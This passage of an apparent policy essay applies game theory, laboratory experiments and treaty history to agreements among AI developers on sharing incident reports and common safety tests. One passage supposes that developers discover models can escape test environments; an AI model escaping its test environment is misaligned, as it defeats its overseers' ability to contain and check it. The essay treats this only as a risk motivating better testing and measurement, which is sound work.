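Joint punishment also helps when omissions are hard to spot. Suppose that in a web of six, each partner has an independent chance of noticing an omission and tells nobody else. With *d* at 0.5, each partner needs at least a 30% chance of noticing. If the partners tell one another and all cut off the offender, only one of the five needs to notice, and a chance of about 11% each gives the necessary 43% chance that at least one will. The advantage shrinks if they all rely on the same clues, such as press reports. Partners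 with pairwise contracts could also warn one another, but only if their confidentiality clauses permit it. Maggi sees spreading such information as a possible role for the World Trade Organization (WTO), which cannot enforce agreements itself but can verify a violation and inform countries that would otherwise not know of it.

Maggi also finds that sanctions by third countries needn't be severe. Beyond a certain point, harsher punishment doesn't increase cooperation, and the threat is needed only for violations by a stronger country against a weaker one. Mild penalties can also work in the reporting game. With six companies, *d* at 0.5 and certain detection, a company suspended for one period loses 7 in present terms, more than the 6 it saves by withholding a report.

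His historical evidence is thin. He acknowledges that nobody has observed explicit multilateral sanctions in the WTO, and suggests that the implicit threat has kept strong countries from abusing weak ones. That is possible, but the absence of sanctions is also consistent with the threat having no effect. He also notes that if monitoring everyone costs more than monitoring one's own partners, multilateral enforcement is worthwhile only when the imbalances are large enough.

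### Leaks and reluctance to expel

Any recipient of a report could leak it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes how the security firm Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, the US reporting centre, of passing information about software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. The firm eventually broke off relations with CERT.

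Suppose five companies trust one another and report under the terms above. Each loses 6 by reporting and receives 16, for a net gain of 10 per period, and the agreement needs a *d* of 0.375. A sixth company, F, has useful reports to offer but poor security, so a company that sends it a report expects to lose 3. If the five admit F, each loses 9 and receives 20, which raises its net gain to 11 but also raises the *d* the agreement needs to 0.45. Admitting F makes the agreement more valuable to the five but also easier to break, because each now saves more by withholding its reports. If the expected loss from sending F a report were above 4, admitting F would leave the five worse off.

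Pairwise agreements handle this easily, since each company can decline to deal with F. A framework agreement does too, if the others don't activate it with F. Under a single agreement with equal rights, the five must either send F everything or keep it out. A hub that removes names from reports before passing them on could reduce the damage enough to let F in, provided the hub doesn't leak.

The threat of expulsion also has to be credible. In the game, when a company is expelled, each of the others loses reports worth 4 per period, so they have a reason to forgive it. If a company expects the others to carry out the threat only half the time, the group of six has to notice 86% of omissions instead of 43%. If it expects them to do so less than 43% of the time, even perfect monitoring isn't enough. The others are probably most tempted to forgive a company that runs the most widely used models,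 since they learn most from its failures. A short suspension may be more credible, because the others soon get the company's reports back.

### When outsiders benefit too

Larger groups do better in the reporting game, which seems to contradict the best-known theory of collective action. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argues that large groups tend to supply too little of a common benefit, because each member receives only a small part of what its own contribution achieves. Such groups therefore need a way to reward contributors or penalise free-riders. The results differ because Olson's free-riders keep the benefit of what others contribute, while a company that withholds a report in the game loses access to everyone else's, a penalty that grows with the group.

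Suppose the companies publish their reports, so outsiders can read them. Each company decides whether to join an agreement, and the members then report if doing so makes them better off as a group. With *c* = 6 and *b* = 4, two members wouldn't report, because a report would cost one of them 6 and bring the other only 4. Three members would, because each report is worth a total of 8 to the other two. Each of the three gains 2, while every outsider gains 12 without writing a report. An outsider that joined would receive the same three reports but have to write one, so its gain would fall to 6. No member leaves, because the other two would then stop reporting.

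The agreement therefore has three members whether the industry has six companies or sixty. The total gain is 42 out of a possible 84 with six companies, and 114 out of a possible 456 with twelve. More valuable reports can make the agreement smaller. If each report is worth 7, two members are enough to make reporting worthwhile, so the third leaves.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reaches a similar conclusion about treaties that no third party can enforce. One of its two models determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. In the other, countries interact repeatedly and must not be tempted to renegotiate after a violation. Both models indicate that when many countries share the resource, agreements achieve little beyond what those countries would do anyway.

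Economists have applied the same kind of participation game to cartels and to research whose benefits spill over to competitors. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, describe a consensus that stable groups are small, except possibly when cooperation would gain little. They note that this consensus rests on examples with particular equations. In Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long's *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (2021), signatories cooperate only partially, and the group can be large and grow over time. A modest agreement might therefore keep more members than an ambitious one.

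Several small agreements may also do better than one large one. If the six companies form two groups of three, all six report. Each writes one report and receives five, for a gain of 14, the same as under a single six-party agreement that held. A company that leaves its group gains only 12, because its two former partners stop reporting and it receives only the other group's three reports. The partners would stop because each would lose 2 by continuing. A six-party agreement could also say that everyone stops if one member leaves, but nobody would believe it, because the remaining five would each gain 10 by continuing.

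VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* makes a comparable argument about climate treaties. It favours negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters, and holds that emissions would still fall if those talks produced two or three competing treaties instead of one. For AI developers, this supports small groups only if the benefits reach outsiders and the groups are the right size. In the example, pairs would be too small, and a group of four would lose a member.

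### A leader who has to punish

Credible punishment becomes more complicated when companies differ in size. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models states that contribute to a public good over many periods. The largest state chooses who should contribute and sets one required level of effort for all contributors. A larger state produces more with the same effort. Since nobody can exclude a free-rider from a public good, the largest state can only punish by halting production for everyone for several periods.

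Two conditions limit what the leader can demand. First, a contributor must lose more from a temporary halt than it saves by shirking. This condition is hardest to meet for small states. Their contributions make little difference to what they receive, so they take part only if the leader asks for little. Second, the leader must prefer the halt to carrying on without the shirker. The threat to halt is least believable against a small state, because the leader would hardly miss its contribution.

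The result is usually a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many members it has) and its depth (how demanding its terms are). But in one of Stone and colleagues' three worked examples, the leader can demand more as the group grows. In their simulations of thousands of systems of states, the leader generally demands more from a smaller group as its own size increases. The contributing states make up 54% to 62% of the potential contributors' total size when there are a few states of varied sizes, but only 32% to 44% when there are many small ones. The frontier AI industry looks more like the first case. A dominant developer would still have trouble enforcing public reporting, because smaller rivals would expect it to keep publishing even if they didn't.

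If the leader can exclude free-riders at some loss to itself, every state contributes. Large leaders are more likely to find the loss worthwhile. Stone and colleagues sometimes call the exclusive arrangement bilateral and the open one multilateral, which is confusing here because the number of agreements isn't part of their model. A single agreement among six developers would be exclusive in their sense if only companies that submit reports could receive them. Their results are therefore evidence for restricting access, but they don't show that pairwise agreements work better.

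They treat an international institution as an investment that lets states notice and punish free-riding sooner, which makes cooperation broader and deeper. Shortening the delay from two periods to one has a similar effect in the reporting game, since it lowers the necessary *d* from 0.55 to 0.3. A body that checks companies' logs every month could therefore be useful even without the power to fine them.

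The trade-off between breadth and depth arises only when the leader cannot fully tailor its demands to each state. The demands needn't be equal, but Stone and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader could set a separate quota for each state, the best arrangement would include everyone. They consider that outcome unrealistic because international agreements almost always set contributions by general rules, which they think avoids wasteful bargaining over quotas. This resembles the choice between member surplus and the cost of separate contracts. Six companies could manage separate quotas more easily than a hundred states, although the companies would still have reason to exaggerate what reporting costs them.

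### Competitors who share security information

Economists have also studied companies that share information about attacks on their computers. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security, where some of what each learns can help the other. In the model, both firms' total expected costs fall when an outside body enforces sharing.

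In the simplest version, a firm can replace some of its own spending with what it learns from its partner. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from the other, so both are as secure as before for less money. If one stops sharing while the other continues, it can cut its spending to 5, while its partner has to go back to spending 10.

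In this model, sharing does not directly harm the sender, so firms withhold information for a different reason than in the reporting game. A firm that receives useful information spends less on its own research and has less to share in return. An AI developer that tells a rival about a dangerous behaviour might likewise find that the rival tests less and discovers less. Gordon and colleagues find that firms free to choose how much to share will share nothing. They make this choice only once, unlike the companies in the reporting game, so nobody can punish them later.

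Even with enforced sharing, the two firms together would gain if either spent slightly more on security than it chooses to, because neither counts the benefit to the other. In some cases, firms cut their spending so much that breaches become more likely. In one numerical example, the probability of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%, but the firm still comes out ahead because it saves more on security than it expects to lose from the added risk.

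Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each firm for the losses its partners actually suffer, minus the losses they would expect if every firm did what was best for the group. Each firm then has the right incentive to spend on security and share information, and the expected charge is zero if all of them do. The body would have to verify losses and know each firm's security well enough to calculate expected losses. This would be hard to do for AI developers, whose failures are newer and whose losses include damaged trust.

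Gal-Or and Ghose get a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Shared information can leak and drive customers away, but sharing can also make the partner's products more attractive. The partner then raises its prices, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. If these gains are large enough relative to the risk of leaks, the firms share some information but never all of it.

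The crucial assumption is that the information one firm shares increases demand for the other's products. If it reduces demand, Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share nothing. Either could be true of AI. Customers may trust a developer more if it learns from its rivals' mistakes, or they may hear about an incident at one company and become wary of all AI agents. The mechanism also makes such an agreement harder to defend to an antitrust authority, because part of the companies' gain comes from weaker price competition. They share more when their products are closer substitutes, because they have more to gain from avoiding a price war.

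### How many companies to start with

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that many international agreements start with a few strongly committed members and expand gradually. As Stone and colleagues summarise the argument, newcomers tend to push for weaker rules, but voting on new members one after another limits how much they can dilute the agreement. The evidence suggests that this order of joining explains the deep integration of the European Union and some environmental institutions.

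The reporting game favours starting with more companies. At *c* = 6 and *b* = 4, three founders need a *d* of 0.75, while six need 0.3. The game assumes that a newcomer brings useful reports and accepts the existing rules, whereas Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are concerned with newcomers that help to rewrite the rules.

A common test fits their approach better. Two or three developers with demanding standards can agree on a suite, and others then have a reason to adopt it because doing so makes their results comparable. The founders would have to make the suite hard for later members to weaken.

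Incident reporting needs enough founding members to make it worthwhile for each of them. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when they join a sharing body one after another, because the first to join commits to a level of sharing, but they attribute this to tacit collusion. Without such an effect, and with *d* at 0.5, the reporting game needs at least four founders even if every omission is discovered.

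## Laboratory experiments on group size and agreement

Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying people to play simple games. One of the most useful here is the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player chooses. AI developers are in a similar position if one careless company can damage the whole industry.

### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had seven groups of 14 to 16 students play this game. In each round, every player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without knowing the others' choices. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level anyone chose, minus 10 cents times the player's own level. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when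 someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The players couldn't talk, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest level.

Nobody can gain by free-riding here, because a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 too. Yet Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* reports that 72% of players in the large groups dropped to 1 within ten rounds. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 96% of players chose 7 by the fifth round, but when they restored it, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds.

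The same students did much better in pairs. With a fixed partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner seems to matter as well as having a small group.

The payoffs help explain why group size matters. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, independently. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50%. In a pair, the partner has to be 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of six, each of the other five has to be about 87% likely to, and in a group of 16, each of the others has to be about 95% likely to.

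*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from this experiment and later ones with similar games. The table shows how often the lowest choice in the fifth round was the best level or the worst.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
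| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Six is already a large group by this measure. But the results support pairwise agreements less than they seem to, because splitting the students into pairs also changed the payoffs, so that each player depended on only one other person. If an accident at any one of six developers would hurt them all, they still depend on the least careful of the six, even with fifteen pairwise agreements. The success of pairs is more relevant to arrangements such as mutual testing, where two companies can benefit from each other's work whatever the rest do.

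### Starting small

Weber's experiment tested whether a large group can succeed if it starts as a pair. Five control groups of 12 students played for 12 rounds, with payoffs 40 cents lower than in the original game. The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups.

Another twelve sessions, with 144 students in total, each began with two players and grew to 12. The others joined on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds.

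Nearly all the starting pairs settled on 7. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached full size, three were between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each of these groups chose a level below 7 on their first turn, so no single timid person caused the failures.

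So coordination survives only if newcomers know how the group has behaved. It may also matter that existing members know the newcomers have this information, but Weber didn't test the two separately. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between the control groups and the groups with informed newcomers is only marginally significant (one-tailed p of about 0.1) when each session counts as one observation.

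The pace of growth also seems to matter. In a related experiment Weber describes, one participant in each of four groups decided when to add people. All four added people too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 at levels 6 and 7. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave or merge groups, and larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups emerged in most of the communities studied.

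For AI developers, this suggests that a company considering an agreement should be able to see whether existing members have run the agreed test and acted on the results. A single agreement can require members to share that record with applicants. Under pairwise contracts, confidentiality clauses could prevent company C from learning whether A and B have kept their promises to each other. Starting with a pair makes sense only if two companies already gain from cooperating. That is plausible for a common test but not true in the reporting game.

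### Choosing whether to be bound

Players in the minimum-effort game could not commit themselves. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave players a way to do so in a game that, unlike the minimum-effort game, rewards free-riding. Their main experiment had 164 subjects, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In every round, each player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common project. Each point in the project earned every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. A player therefore always earns more by keeping a point than by contributing it, although the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

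Of the 164 subjects, 88 could form an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Players first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required unanimous approval. Its members split a cost of 2 points, while outsiders chose how much to contribute. The other 76 subjects played without this option.

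The table shows what players would earn if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the willing players approved the organisation. If nobody contributed and no organisation formed, everyone would earn 20.

| Return per point | Willing players | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
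| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

If players care only about their own earnings, one would expect them to form the smallest profitable organisation, which has three members in the first version and two in the second. The same reasoning leads to small, stable groups in models of environmental treaties. But players usually refused to form an organisation that left someone free to benefit without contributing, even when they would have earned more by forming it. Of the organisations that did form, 83% in the first version and 68% in the second included all four players.

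Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness. Companies may care less about fairness than students do, but they care about falling behind a competitor that skips the tests. So if one large developer refuses to join an agreement, the others may abandon it even though they would still gain from it.

The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first version. In the second, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The second version also provided some evidence that failed attempts lowered contributions. When players could have formed an organisation but didn't, they contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option (p = 0.07).

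The vote worked somewhat like a treaty's minimum number of signatories, except that any willing player could insist on a higher minimum after seeing how many others had volunteered. Players often held out for all four. Developers could instead fix the minimum in advance, say at four companies out of six, so that no signatory could later block the agreement because two rivals had stayed out. The experiment didn't test such a rule, and some companies might respond to it by not signing.

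### When nobody knows how much is enough

With a new risk, the parties may not know how much precaution would prevent a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), using 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips. The chips represented emissions cuts, but the experimenters didn't tell the players this. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose.

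In the simplest treatment, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In the others, the size of the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after players had bought their chips. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount they would contribute themselves, but neither was binding. Each treatment had ten groups.

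| Treatment | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 158 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 155 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player bought far fewer than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged slightly more on average, but most broke their pledges.

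A known threshold makes each person's contribution decisive. If nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip within the possible range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment that every chip brings. An expensive chip costs €1, so the buyer loses money on it, although it is worth €2 to the ten players together.

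Reducing the uncertainty might be enough to restore cooperation. On these payoffs, buying the last chip would pay for itself if the range of possible thresholds were about 15 chips wide instead of 100. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the uncertainty was below a certain level and fail above it. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

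Developers who discover that models can escape test environments don't know how much damage an escape could do or how much testing would prevent one. These experiments suggest that uncertainty about how much testing is enough would undermine their pledges more than uncertainty about the damage. Better measurement of the risk could therefore make any form of agreement easier to keep.

Barrett and Dannenberg also suggest changing the incentives, for example with technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. A common test suite also becomes more valuable as more companies adopt it, but each company would still have to decide how much to spend on fixing the problems the tests reveal.

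### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments directly compares pairwise with group-wide negotiation. An experiment that did might give groups of six the same task and payoffs, but let half the groups talk only in pairs and the other half only all together. The closest evidence is about whether communication helps at all. Weber notes that it improves coordination in small groups, but that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

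The experiments also provide little evidence about transaction costs. Kosfeld and colleagues charged each organisation 2 points regardless of its size, and nobody had to draft, translate or amend anything, or get a lawyer's approval before telling other players what they intended to do. The results are therefore evidence about whether an agreement would work, but provide hardly any evidence about which form would have lower transaction costs.

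Within each experiment, players had the same options and faced the same costs, so tailored agreements had no member surplus to avoid. Some climate experiments vary the players, and Hurlstone reviews how differences in wealth, responsibility and exposure to risk affect cooperation.

The players were also mostly individuals deciding alone, whereas company decisions involve many people. That could make coordination easier, since Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, report efficiency gains when teams make the choices. The stakes were small too. In the original minimum-effort experiment, a player could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. A developer deciding whether to delay a model has far more to lose by being the only one to hold back, but it also has more reason to spend months negotiating assurances.

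A more serious problem is that contributions in these games were easy to verify. The experimenter announced the true minimum, Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw what everyone had bought, and Kosfeld and colleagues' organisations made their members contribute. (In an additional treatment with 52 subjects, members could withhold points but lost more than they gained, and the results were similar apart from slower learning.) Omissions by AI developers are harder to spot, so incident reporting would probably succeed less often than cooperation did in the laboratory, under any form of agreement.

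Finally, the chips and points in these games contained no trade secrets, so none of the games tested whether players would share information with one trusted partner that they would withhold from a larger group.

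## Treaty networks in investment, tax and arms control

Governments have real secrets to protect and treaties to draft, unlike players in a laboratory. In several fields, there is a long record of which form of agreement they chose and how it worked.

### Investment: thousands of pairs and a template

A bilateral investment treaty protects each country's investors in the other, for instance by limiting when a government may seize a foreign-owned factory and setting how much it must then pay the owner. Thompson and Verdier count more than 2,700 such treaties, and 176 countries have at least one. No comprehensive multilateral investment treaty exists.

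They attribute this largely to how little effort each treaty takes. Most investor countries begin with a model treaty, so the two governments negotiate changes to a familiar text instead of writing a new one. As the treaties became more alike, they also became easier to interpret. The talks cover few issues and involve few domestic interest groups. Monitoring also takes little effort, because a company knows immediately if a government seizes its factory.

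Treaties based on the template still differ in what they count as an investment, how strongly they protect it and how they settle disputes.

Attempts at a common investment text failed. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, rejected a universal duty to pay "prompt, adequate and effective compensation" for seized property. Later negotiations on a Multilateral Agreement on Investment also collapsed. Thompson and Verdier argue that because some host countries were so reluctant, a common text would have either created a large member surplus or required very little. The World Trade Organization's agreement on investment measures requires little and covers only a narrow range of issues.

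The reluctance of poor host countries doesn't fully explain why the Multilateral Agreement on Investment failed. The talks took place in the late 1990s at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich countries, and even they couldn't agree on matters such as exceptions for cultural industries.

Bargaining power may also have mattered. Thompson and Verdier cite the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's argument that rich countries have more leverage when they deal with poorer ones separately. They object that powerful states don't always negotiate in pairs, as this argument would predict. The objection is fair against a general theory of treaties, but leverage could still explain the choice in this field. A large AI developer might likewise get better terms from five small rivals separately than from all five together.

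The network also has many gaps. Its 2,700 treaties cover only about 18% of the 15,400 possible pairs among 176 countries. Many of the pairs without a treaty probably have little investment to protect, so these gaps do less harm than a missing agreement between two AI developers would.

Agreements between developers would also be harder to monitor than investment treaties. An investor knows when it has lost a factory, but a withheld incident report is much harder to notice.

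### Tax: one text, activated pair by pair

If a company based in country A earns a profit in country B, both countries may want to tax that profit. A double-tax treaty divides the right to tax it between them. Every dollar that B may tax is potentially one less for A to tax, so the two countries have to bargain over the split. A fair split depends on how much each invests in the other.

Thompson and Verdier summarise the political scientist Thomas Rixen's (2010) explanation of this network. He argues that a multilateral organisation keeps transaction costs down, while bilateral bargaining is better for dividing gains as long as the deals don't affect third parties. If they do, he considers a multilateral agreement more appropriate. The OECD's model tax convention fits the first part of his argument, since the OECD maintains a standard text and each pair of countries bargains over the tax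 rates and exceptions.

Tax treaties can affect third parties, though. Suppose country B grants a low tax rate to companies from country A but not to those from country C. A company from C can set up a subsidiary in A and claim the low rate. C's government has conceded nothing to B, and now has less reason to. By the 2010s, governments wanted to close such loopholes in thousands of treaties, and renegotiating each treaty separately would have taken many years.

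The OECD's 2017 multilateral convention lets governments amend many bilateral tax treaties together. It applies to a treaty only if both parties have listed that treaty for amendment. Governments must meet minimum standards on treaty abuse and dispute resolution but can opt out of many other provisions. The bilateral treaties stay in force with the agreed changes. This makes the current rules harder to work out, because readers have to check the original treaty alongside the choices both governments made.

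AI developers could copy this arrangement. Six companies with fifteen pairwise testing agreements could replace an outdated test by signing one amending agreement, while keeping the confidentiality terms each pair had negotiated. To update all fifteen agreements, both companies in each pair would still have to make compatible choices.

Automatic exchange of bank account information is closer to a pure framework agreement. Under a common standard, banks identify accounts held by foreign residents and report the owner, balance and income to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the owner's country of residence. The first governments signed the multilateral agreement for this exchange in 2014.

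A government that signs must also confirm that it has the necessary laws and data safeguards, and submit a list of the countries with which it wants to exchange information. Two countries start exchanging information only once both have met these conditions and listed each other, so signing doesn't oblige a government to send data to every other signatory. A country can also choose to send information without receiving any, which suits places that have no income tax.

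All signatories use the same data format, so a bank can collect information once for every partner. A government that distrusts another's data security can leave that country off its list.

The same freedom lets a government sign the text but avoid the partners that most want its data, so a signature means little unless the active pairs are known. The Global Forum, an international body that reviews tax transparency, reduces this problem by expecting participants to exchange information with every interested partner that meets the standards. The United States stayed out of the 2014 agreement and relied on bilateral deals under its own law, which shows that a framework doesn't stop a powerful party from staying out when it prefers its own terms.

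If AI developers signed a framework agreement on incident reports, an outside reviewer could check each company's security once, so every partner wouldn't have to check it separately. The developers would also need to publish which pairs of companies were sharing reports. Otherwise, a company could advertise its membership while sharing with nobody.

### Nuclear weapons: a treaty, side deals and sanctions

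The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. Verdier divides the countries without recognised nuclear arsenals into three groups by how much they would lose by joining. Those that would lose little, such as Mexico and Sweden, joined on the terms of the treaty alone. The middle group also needed side deals. For example, the United States blocked South Korea's purchase of a plant that could separate plutonium by threatening to stop deliveries to a reactor under construction and promising to keep its troops in the country. For the most reluctant countries, including India, Pakistan and Israel, neither the treaty nor the available side deals were enough.

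His model resembles the founder's problem described earlier, but adds cheating and punishment. The nuclear powers act as one founder, and every other country has one local rival. A country gains *z* from being the only one of the two with nuclear weapons, and building them costs *c*. If it stays out of the treaty, the founder imposes a sanction *d*. If it joins, it receives a reward *a*, but it may still cheat, with probability *q* of escaping detection. If caught, it loses the reward and incurs a penalty *s*.

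A country whose rival has disarmed would get *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out and arming, so the reward must be at least

*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*.

To prevent cheating at that reward, the penalty must be at least

*s* = *d* + *q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*).

With invented values of *z* = 10, *c* = 4, *d* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, the reward is 4 and the penalty has to be 8. Raising the sanction on outsiders to 3 lowers the reward to 3 but raises the penalty to 9, because members with smaller rewards lose less when they are caught. If the sanction stays at 2 but cheats escape detection three times out of four, the penalty has to be 20. An AI agreement that pressured companies to join without checking what they did after joining would have the same weakness.

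Verdier tests the argument using data on whether and when 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries in a long-standing military rivalry ratified at a rate 41% lower than similar countries without one. Countries with a defence guarantee from a superpower ratified at a rate 71% higher than those without. American aid made little difference.

These results are weaker evidence for bilateral agreements than they appear. In his first analysis, neither threats nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect. The pattern emerged only after he separated out members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. These members were slower to ratify, for reasons he can't fully explain. He also counts NATO guarantees as bilateral, although NATO is a multilateral alliance. The estimates therefore suggest that reluctant countries needed extra inducements,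 but not that these had to come through pairwise agreements.

The founders also had to stay united. From 1977, the countries that exported nuclear fuel and technology disagreed over whether to sell equipment that could help make weapons. Their group didn't meet or update its list of controlled exports for thirteen years. During this period, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the periods before and after. Iraq, a treaty member, hid a weapons programme with 7,000 employees from inspectors for nearly a decade. Verdier attributes the slowdown to weaker sanctions and monitoring, but the recovery coincided with the end of the Cold War, and his data can't separate the two explanations.

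Trade and climate agreements also combine general rules with special terms. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO, set common rules, and many members also have separate trade deals. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead put the special terms in the treaty itself. Only 38 countries accepted binding emissions targets, and Japan, Canada and Russia ratified after winning permission to count more of the carbon absorbed by their land. Thompson and Verdier point out that separate deals spare a founder from justifying each concession publicly, while a single text lets weaker parties bargain as a group.

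### Do larger agreements achieve less?

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) reports that the few studies comparing different agreements had found little support for the idea that adding members weakens an agreement. One study even found that agreements with more founding members tended to have more demanding terms. Adding members could weaken an agreement that has to suit its most reluctant member, but breadth needn't reduce depth if members can commit to different levels of effort, as in Stone and colleagues' model. The political scientist Michael Gilligan makes the same point.

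An agreement could still weaken as it grows. Bearce and colleagues test this on the GATT and the WTO with a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. They measure an agreement's depth by how much more two countries import from each other when both are members. Their main analysis uses 681,086 annual trade flows from 1948 to 2012 and adjusts for lasting features of each pair and for yearly changes in each country. The table also shows two alternative analyses.

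| Analysis | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | About 20% more trade with 10 members, no clear effect above about 60 | Positive effect with 98 members, no clear effect by about 148 |
| Stricter method that also includes pairs with no trade | No clear effect at any size | Positive effect below about 125 members |
| Fewer controls, with informal participants included | More than doubled trade at the start, with a smaller positive effect later | Positive effect at the start, none above about 134 members |

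The WTO's effect declines in every analysis, but the GATT's declines in only two. In the main data, smaller preferential trade agreements also raised trade more on average, by about 50% compared with 8% for the GATT and WTO combined.

The large number of trade flows makes these estimates look more precise than they are. Membership has only one value per year, so the main analysis has 47 years of data for the GATT and 18 for the WTO. Membership also rose over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed. For instance, the GATT may have made the easiest tariff cuts first. When the estimates allow each organisation's effect to change with its age, the decline with membership becomes steeper for the GATT and weaker for the WTO, but remains in both.

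Economists disagree about the average effect of the GATT and WTO on trade. Subramanian and Wei, in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, estimate that the system increased world trade by about 120%, and that much of the benefit went to industrial countries that negotiated actively. On paper, members' commitments deepened as the system grew. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) note that eight rounds of talks reduced average industrial tariffs to below 4% while membership rose from 23 to 161. The ninth round then stalled.

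Bearce and colleagues blame consensus, which in practice gave every member a veto. Members couldn't agree to ban new kinds of trade barriers, so they could use them to replace tariffs. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that right, but one member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so, and in December 2019 only one judge remained of the three needed to hear a case. Goldstein and Sykes trace what they call America's informal exit from the WTO partly to consensus and to the rule that members must accept a package of agreements whole or not at all. They also blame overactive appeal judges, and consider the original GATT more flexible.

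So the voting rule may matter more than the number of members, which strengthens the case for letting a large majority of developers update a common test. Developers could also let willing members adopt a stricter test without the rest.

A shallow agreement can also be a sensible choice. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) shows formally that tariff agreements can remain efficient under great-power rivalry even if governments keep control of their domestic standards. Developers might similarly agree on what to report while each company decides how to run its safety research.

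### Why the outcomes can't simply be compared

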